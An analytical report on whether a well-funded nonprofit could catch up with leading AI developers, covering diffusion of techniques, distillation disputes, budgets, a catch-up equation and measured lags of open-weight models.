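# Whether a well-funded nonprofit can shape a race to advanced AI, and what catching up could achieve

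## What the question asks

A race to advanced AI is a contest among developers, and among the states where they work, to be first to build AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work, including AI research itself. This includes what writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence. A nonprofit with a lot of money, though less than the leading companies have, might hope to change the outcome by reproducing what the leaders have already shown to be possible, and perhaps by staying close behind them. The question is whether that could work, and at what budget.

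### The race and its leaders

AI developers tend to avoid calling their competition a race in public. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, does call it a race and lists what they are racing for: AGI, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), talent, the best models, or just the top scores on tests. Siegler was writing in August, during a partial slowdown, and compared it to the yellow flag in motor racing, except that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. States compete for the same things. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the United States and China as the main rivals and expects their contest to intensify.

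When several projects work towards the same goal, each has a reason to get there first, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that this incentive could be strong enough to make projects neglect safety. AI Impacts, a research group, has questioned the word "race". Chess champions may play chess furiously at an event where every prize is for checkers, but that does not make it a chess tournament. Similarly, developers may all be hurrying even though it is not clear that hurrying benefits the developer who does it. So "race" describes how developers behave and leaves open whether speed benefits them.

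The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time. At the end of November 2026, three American companies share it: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which of them leads depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 65, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. It had only just moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at about 174 on a different index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks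 from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity.

None of these models is clearly advanced AI yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Followers are developers working to reach what a leader has already reached. They include Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It is also the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A follower's lag, the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now, is more useful than the 18-point gap, which does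 not measure time. A fast follower keeps its lag to months.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, software feeds the network a stretch of text or code, checks how much probability the network assigned to the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. The standard score, the loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a model that predicts better has a lower loss. Parekh, reading values from a chart that OpenAI published in November 2026, puts the loss of OpenAI's models at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company measures loss on its own data, however,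 so a follower cannot directly compare its loss with a leader's.

After this first stage, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where people or automatic checks can reward success. This training enables it to answer questions, write software or carry out long pieces of work.

Four ingredients go into all this:

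- Computation ("compute") comes from specialised chips in data centres. The developer pays for most training before the model earns anything, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described that upfront cost as "really big" in remarks that the trade magazine R&D World reported.
- Data means text and code from the internet and from licensed collections, material that paid experts write, and more and more material that other models generate. One special case matters to followers: distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it takes on some of the stronger model's abilities.
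- Algorithms are the methods: the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, the way the later training hands out rewards. Better algorithms get more from each chip.
- Skilled staff know which methods work at large scale, including much that nobody has written down. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, a figure that the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took from the company's share prospectus.

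Effective compute is the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would therefore have the same effective compute if its algorithms were ten times as efficient. The follower can read about an algorithm or hire someone who knows it, but it has to buy or rent chips.

### What a nonprofit might change

An organisation could change who develops advanced AI first, how quickly and safely they do so, or who then controls it and shares in its benefits. Improving one of these outcomes may not improve the others.

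Who reaches advanced AI first matters if developers differ. For example, Forethought notes that one project could be more likely than another to invest in safety, to protect its model's weights from theft, or to avoid helping anyone establish a lasting tyranny. A nonprofit could directly change who gets there first by reaching advanced AI before everyone else or by helping a careful company overtake a careless one.

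Speed and safety need to be considered together because safety work takes time. Forethought emphasises the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, when a pause would be most valuable but a close race would make pausing hardest. It reasons that if the United States were well ahead of China, it would have less need to race and more time to stop and check, so developing faster now could allow more caution later. Competition can also encourage safety, since rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. An outside organisation might therefore affect safety without building the winning system, for example if a leading developer adopted its tests.

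The third outcome, control and benefits, is still undecided even if the first developer is careful and its system works as intended. A single project could gain great power, whereas projects that compete for customers have a strong incentive to sell good services widely and cheaply. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2025), proposes another way of sharing, in which corporations build AGI and people and institutions in many countries own shares in them. The obvious way for a nonprofit to influence this outcome is to release a fully open model, with public weights, training data and code. This can widen access to the technology even if the nonprofit has no say over who builds the most powerful system.

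### Three reasons to follow

Followers can want quite different things from catching up. The most ambitious aim is to overtake, and so to decide directly how the first advanced AI behaves and who may use it. This need not be hopeless just because the leaders started earlier. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, imagines OpenAI's GPT-6 training GPT-7, which in turn trains GPT-8; a fast follower could then take GPT-8 and use it to train GPT-9. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, access to the latest one might be worth more than the years of work behind it. (The follower would still need that access, and the chips.)

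A second reason is influence. An organisation a few months behind the frontier might study models nearly as strong as the best, speak with authority about what they can do, or have a voice when developers and governments agree on rules, without ever leading. A catch-up strategy is a plan to gain influence by replicating the leaders' results and staying close behind them, whether or not the follower also hopes to overtake them.

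Replication from well behind is a more modest project. It aims to give researchers and the public a model they can open up and examine, so a lag of a year or two may be acceptable. EleutherAI began this way. Its founders, volunteers on a chat server, wanted an open alternative to GPT-3 after OpenAI kept the model's code private, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

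### Charities, companies and their hybrids

The word "nonprofit" can refer to more than one legal arrangement, and the arrangement determines who can put money in and what they can expect in return.

An ordinary American charity, called a 501(c)(3) after a section of the tax code, has no owners. It cannot sell shares or pay out profits, so it depends on gifts, grants and its own earnings. This can seriously limit its funding. A prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, over thirty times its yearly budget, if it would give up its charitable status, and EleutherAI declined.

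A nonprofit-controlled company is meant to get around that limit. It can pay investors, but a nonprofit chooses or oversees its board. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's board in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that it could not otherwise raise enough money for advanced research.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It has shareholders, and a nonprofit doesn't have to be involved. It differs from other for-profit companies in its directors' duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public, lists three things that a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance: its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit. Anthropic's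 stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

Anthropic has added a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its board. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. thezvi reads this arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

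A nonprofit can also control a public benefit corporation. But a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it is just a company with a mission, so this report includes it as a comparison.

### How much money counts as a lot

In this report, "well-resourced" means having a yearly budget of about $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. Even the lowest of these is large for a charity. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI received about $137 million in donations over its first four years, or about $34 million a year. EleutherAI has run on less than $3 million a year.

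Another way to judge a budget is to compare it with what the companies spend. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's expense on compute and infrastructure at $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. The table compares each budget with that daily rate and shows the endowment needed to support it if a foundation spent 5 per cent of its assets each year.

| Yearly budget | Endowment needed at 5% a year | Anthropic's compute spending, at its third-quarter rate |
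|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 billion | just under one day |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | about nine days |
| $10 billion | $200 billion | about three months |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nonprofit, because Anthropic's bill includes the cost of running its models for customers, which an organisation with few customers would not have to match. But the bill is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in all of 2025, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports commitments of more than $475 billion over the next seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is roughly $48 billion to $68 billion a year, so even the $10 billion budget would cover at most about a fifth of it.

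### The strategy as a chain of claims

The case for a catch-up strategy rests on four claims, each of which needs the ones before it.

1. Techniques spread. What the leaders discover reaches other developers, through publications, departing staff, distillation or plain imitation, soon enough to be of use. Economists call this diffusion.
2. Money buys proximity. Once techniques spread, a budget at one of the three levels is enough to keep the lag short.
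3. Proximity gives influence. A developer close behind the frontier can affect who arrives first, how safely they do it or who benefits, in ways that an organisation without such models could not.
4. The influence outweighs the added speed. One more competitor may make the others hurry, and the good it does has to exceed that harm.

The fourth claim is about the strategy's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the organisation in the race and what would have happened without it. A nonprofit that trains a safer model than its rivals achieves little if a company would have trained a similar one a month later anyway.

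How much of the chain a nonprofit needs depends on its aim. To replicate the leaders' work from well behind, it needs techniques to spread and a modest amount of money, but hardly any proximity to the leaders. To overtake them, it needs more than the second claim offers, because that claim would still leave it slightly behind.

The whole chain also depends on the organisation keeping its mission. Once it has gained influence, it must still want to use it for the public purpose that justified joining the race. Funders already worry about this. When EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, asks large foundations for money, they ask how they can know that her organisation won't "pull an OpenAI".

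## How techniques spread from leading laboratories to followers

A follower saves time and money only if it can get the leader's work without redoing it. Some of that work is easy to copy. A paper can describe a new network design, and a competent team can try it within days. Know-how is harder to pass on, such as how to keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips or what to do when the loss suddenly jumps. Private data stays with its owner unless someone copies it. Some methods do little for a small developer even when they are widely known, because they work well only with a very large amount of computation.

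### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Two years later, Ben Cottier traced the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta was the first developer to deliberately replicate GPT-3, after 23 months. Its OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI had also tried, but its GPT-NeoX-20B had only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters.

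DeepMind was quick to build a model like GPT-3 because it already had the chips, the engineers and the means of collecting text. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratories had lacked only the insight into how useful such a model would be and how predictably models improve with size. They learned this from GPT-3. Other developers also had to find chips and people. Compute was their main obstacle, followed by expertise. Data was a smaller obstacle, and most of the algorithmic insights were public.

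Cottier estimated total compute spending, including experiments and failed attempts, at $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. But part of the saving on compute came from newer chips, up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, and a developer can get that saving by waiting, whether or not it copies anything.

These estimates are rough, and many span a factor of ten. The study is also dated, because in every case Cottier examined, the developer had published its model's design and training settings. He thought it 70 per cent likely that the top three developers would become more closed, and OpenAI soon did when its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method.

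### Papers, and knowing that something works

Followers can learn both specific settings and general ideas from published papers, and a general idea can save them much more compute. EleutherAI took its hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training, such as how much each step adjusts the model) from the GPT-3 paper, which saved it about a month. Cottier estimated that publishing all of a model's hyperparameters saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its compute. In 2022 DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Cottier estimated that developers who followed this rule could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

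The leader can publish late or not at all. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's for about nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Rivals may still make the same discoveries themselves. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have discovered GPT-3's capabilities, or the scaling laws behind them, in about six months, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months.

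A company can hide its method more easily than the fact that it works, because it can hardly sell a product without revealing that the product exists. Followers learn that the method works on the day of the announcement, which helps them decide which approaches to drop and justify a large budget. But this knowledge is most useful to a developer that already has everything else it needs. A nonprofit with $10 billion a year might act on it as DeepMind did. One with $100 million is closer to the position of EleutherAI, which knew that GPT-3 worked but lacked the resources to match it.

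### People, code and finished models

Engineers who change employers bring much knowledge that isn't in published papers, especially about what failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier estimated that in 2022 only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with $2 million for compute. By his estimate, a developer with $10 million could make more mistakes and needed about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience.

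Leading laboratories can use confidentiality agreements and pay to slow the spread of techniques through hiring. They have less power to stop staff from joining a rival, since California law voids most non-compete clauses. A charity is at a disadvantage in recruiting because it has no shares to offer and must rely on salaries and its mission. Recruits' knowledge also goes out of date, so a follower that relies on it has to keep hiring.

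Public code and datasets help weaker followers most. Cottier estimated that the lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI's model by two months and Meta's by two weeks. EleutherAI lost about another month because it didn't have a large enough dataset or the code to process it. Each release makes the next one easier, a process Cottier called a diffusion cascade.

An open-weight release transfers a finished model as fast as anyone can download it. Recipients can run the model, study it and train it further, though they may learn little about how to build the next one. A leader can prevent this transfer by keeping its weights private, as the three companies at the frontier do with their best models. A nonprofit would therefore be downloading models mostly from other followers. Starting from Kimi K3.1 Pro could save it a very expensive training run, but would only bring it level with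 Moonshot, which developed the model.

Leaks and theft can transfer almost anything, including unpublished know-how. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Cottier set leaks and espionage aside because they did not seem to have mattered for GPT-3-like models. They could matter far more if AI systems come to build their successors, since anyone who stole the weights would gain the equivalent of a research staff. Leaders can respond with better security. A nonprofit can't lawfully use leaks or theft, but it may have to compete with developers who do.

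### Distillation step by step

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). A follower can do this without access to the teacher's weights.

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and collects many thousands of prompts that exercise it. Another model can write most of them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with whatever reasoning the teacher reveals.
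3. It throws away bad answers. With software it can run tests, and elsewhere it can ask a model to grade.
4. It trains the student on the rest, as in ordinary training, with the teacher's answers as the text to predict.

If the developer also has the teacher's weights, it can read the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word and train the student to match all of them, which gives the student more information than a single chosen word does.

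The developer of a teacher model may have spent heavily on trial and error to find good ways of solving a problem. A follower that trains a student model on the teacher's answers gets worked examples for the price of the queries, but not the training data or the method that produced them. The student model must already be fairly capable, or it will imitate the form of the answers and fail on new problems.

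Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also describes developers using its model Claude to generate tasks for later training and to grade a student model's attempts. It lists several ways a leading laboratory can respond: look for repetitive prompts across coordinated accounts, verify customers more strictly, share warning signs with other companies, and alter products so that their outputs make worse training material. These measures are difficult to apply because a paying customer and a distiller may ask the same question.

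### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, distillation can start on a new model almost as soon as customers can use it.

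Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs in the infrastructure they used. It added that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with all three companies and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

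The largest dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. About a week later, Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions if the government found that distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. A Chinese embassy spokesperson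 called the allegations unfounded.

Some public evidence suggests that Kimi K3's training data included Claude's outputs. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. It also reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, who found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. But some of Claude's outputs could have come from conversations posted online, and the evidence doesn't show which Claude model wrote them.

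*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. A pseudonymous commentator told followers that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before it could have distilled Fable 5. This would be a strong objection if true, but the commentator is not a very reliable source, and the timing would not rule out distillation from an earlier Claude.

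Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* also notes. Counting exchanges does not settle the question. Even at 5,000 words each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 750 million words, a tiny amount beside the trillions used in a model's first stage of training, but a model can learn far more from a good worked solution than from an average web page. Only Moonshot could run the clean test, which would be to train K3 again without any of Claude's outputs and compare the two models.

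These companies still needed chips even with distillation. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000.

### Could a nonprofit distil lawfully?

Business Today reports that Anthropic and OpenAI generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs without permission. Charitable status is unlikely to exempt a nonprofit, because a free assistant would be a substitute for the companies' products and could well count as a competitor even if it never earned anything. Using false accounts to get around the terms would be a poor start for an organisation that wants public trust and a voice in setting rules.

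The nonprofit could ask for permission to distil a company's model, perhaps for a narrow research project. It could train its own large model and distil that into smaller ones, as frontier companies routinely do. Or it could distil an open-weight model whose licence expressly permits this, such as DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025.

A nonprofit that distils an open-weight model starts out behind, because that model already lags the leading ones. The nonprofit may also be drawn into a dispute. If a Chinese developer did distil Claude, a nonprofit that distils the Chinese model gets some of Claude's abilities second-hand. Its licence to use the Chinese model might be valid, but the American government was already considering action against companies that distil, and the nonprofit's donors might not want to wait for the outcome.

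### Many small gains or a few large ones

How far a follower can get through these channels depends partly on whether AI progress comes from many small advances or a few large ones. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected many modest advances, which different groups would make and then copy, sell or trade. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough for one project's system to begin improving itself, and that the project could then keep the gains and pull far ahead of everyone else.

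If Hanson was right, a follower can do well, because each thing it lacks is small and somebody will probably supply it. But other followers can do the same, so being close to the front is less special. Yudkowsky's picture is much worse for a catch-up strategy. Money can't buy an insight that the leader has kept secret, and by the time the insight spreads, the race may be over. A follower might discover it before then, but it would have to do its own research, and copying would help little.

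The history of language models does not clearly support either side. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small, modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested had together reduced it by less than a factor of ten at small scale.

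The researchers then compared the Transformer, the network design Google researchers published in 2017, with the older LSTM, which processes text one word after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling multiplies this by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, which was a factor of about 3,360.

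The gains were few and large, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but both of the big ones were in public papers, so followers knew about them. Small followers lacked the compute to benefit fully from them.

This evidence is limited because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the big factors are extrapolations. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, the training by reward on which developers now spend much of their effort. If the result does carry over, small laboratories have a second problem. They could read about an important method and still overlook it, because a method that matters at scale may look ordinary in a small experiment.

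### What a small budget can still copy

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of scale-dependence by setting capability equal to min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and a published discovery raises *A* from 10 to 100. The leader's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but the follower's stays at 100 because, with only 10 units of compute, it gains nothing from raising *A* above 10.

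Another possible explanation in the same work is that algorithms favour large scale because compute was growing and researchers designed for that growth. If so, an organisation that worked on methods for small budgets might find gains that the leaders had no reason to look for.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance near the frontier. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell by a factor of 50, due to both field-wide progress and techniques particular to individual companies.

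These results don't necessarily conflict with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale when they tested designs and training procedures. Mertens and colleagues measured finished models, so their figures also include the effects of better data, later training and distillation from stronger models. Some of a company's "secret sauce" may therefore come from distillation.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports this view. Its researchers trained small models using combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a follower could benefit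 from one without the other.

This is good news for a nonprofit that wants to replicate from well behind, since everything in the podcast's experiment was public. It is less useful to one that hopes to stay close to the leaders, because the experiment was tiny by frontier standards, and careful filtering of data may matter less for large models. Leaders can also keep their best data secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows that poorer developers' models could catch up much more slowly if companies stop their innovations from spreading.

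### An equation for following

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines copying and original research in one equation. His subject is how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI, but the equation describes any leader and follower. In its simplest form it is

follower's progress per month = *a* + δ*G*

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is what the follower achieves through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. When the follower draws level there is nothing left to copy, and the second term is zero. In the fuller version, own research speeds up as the follower's compute grows and its models get better at helping.

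Suppose the leader halts with a gap of *G*₀. Own research removes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while copying removes a fixed share of whatever is left. The follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ months, with *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*

so *u* compares copying with own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was *G*₀ / (*a* + δ*G*₀) months. Dividing *T* by the lag leaves an expression in *u* alone, (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

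The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that the follower is about six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan divided the second figure by the first to get a ratio of 2, which makes *u* about 3.9 and the share of progress that comes from copying about 80 per cent. His fuller version gives 81 per cent.

The table works through the simple version. One unit is the progress that the follower was making each month before the halt.

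| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Monthly gain from copying | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

A follower catches up mostly by copying at first, but copying contributes almost nothing by the end. If the follower did no research of its own, its gap with the leading laboratory would halve about every five months and never quite close.

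A leader that keeps advancing is even harder to catch. If it advances at speed *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*) / δ, so the follower overtakes only if its own research speed, *a*, exceeds *v*. In Gan's fuller calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. The leader could cut the share of its compute used for research from half to under 1 per cent and stay ahead. It could even pause for three years and still reach the final milestone first. The follower would pass it during the pause but would then have no one to copy, and the leader would overtake it after restarting.

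More compute can make up for a lack of copying. Gan also considers a follower that copies nothing and starts six months behind, but has as much research capacity as the leader. It catches up with a halted leader in 4.4 months. This follower is effectively a second leader that started late, and a nonprofit would need the leader's resources to be in that position.

The 81 per cent follows from the two judgments and was not measured. In the simple version, a lag of four months instead of six would raise the share to 94 per cent, and a lag of eight months would lower it to 58 per cent. Gan also finds that halving the copying rate would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, which gives some idea of what a leader could gain from secrecy and security.

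Some evidence also counts against the form of the equation. If followers copy a share of the gap, a follower's next model should be stronger when its rival is stronger. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) looks for this pattern and doesn't find it. Developers improve more in areas where they are behind, but this seems to depend more on their own weakness than on their rivals' strength. Diminishing returns may explain this, since early improvements are easier than later ones. However, the analysis compares developers within each quarter, so it could miss techniques that reach all of them at once.

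For a nonprofit, the equation's biggest problem is that it leaves out how many chips the follower has. If the leader advances at a constant speed, the equation implies that a follower with no research of its own could stay about seven and a half months behind indefinitely. That can't be right, because a follower that has read every paper and hired the right people still has to train the model, so its copying rate must depend on its supply of chips.

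## How far behind followers run, and what it costs to stay close

Most followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. Several groups have measured how far behind they are in practice.

### The measured lags

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The lag on a given day is the time since the best closed model was only about as good as the best open-weight model is that day.

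Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

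This test favors followers because noisy scores make it easier to pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months.

Other groups have used different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at the same field three months later. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight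 Models?* (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Measured by | Month in 2026 | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | May | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
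| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The range in AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag may therefore be longer on longer tasks, although AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

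AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so followers seemed to be gaining on the leaders in hacking. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether followers would match the large jumps it had seen in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a joint preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking.

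### What the figures miss

A developer can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, either deliberately or by training on similar problems. This makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI lists this problem as a limitation of its estimate, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with models two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are private, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used a method from school examinations that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

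*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then converts each ability into a score. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's 96. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, where DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's 78. Tuning could explain this, but GPQA-Diamond could also be too easy for both models, since scores that bunch together near 100 per cent can hide a real difference. CAISI, an American agency, committed to its list of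 benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly.

To discourage developers from tuning models to its index, Artificial Analysis has rebuilt it so that they cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. At the start of September, Mozilla put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on that index at three points. By the end of November it was 18 points. The leaders had released new flagship models in between, so it is hard to tell how much of the widening is due to the test.

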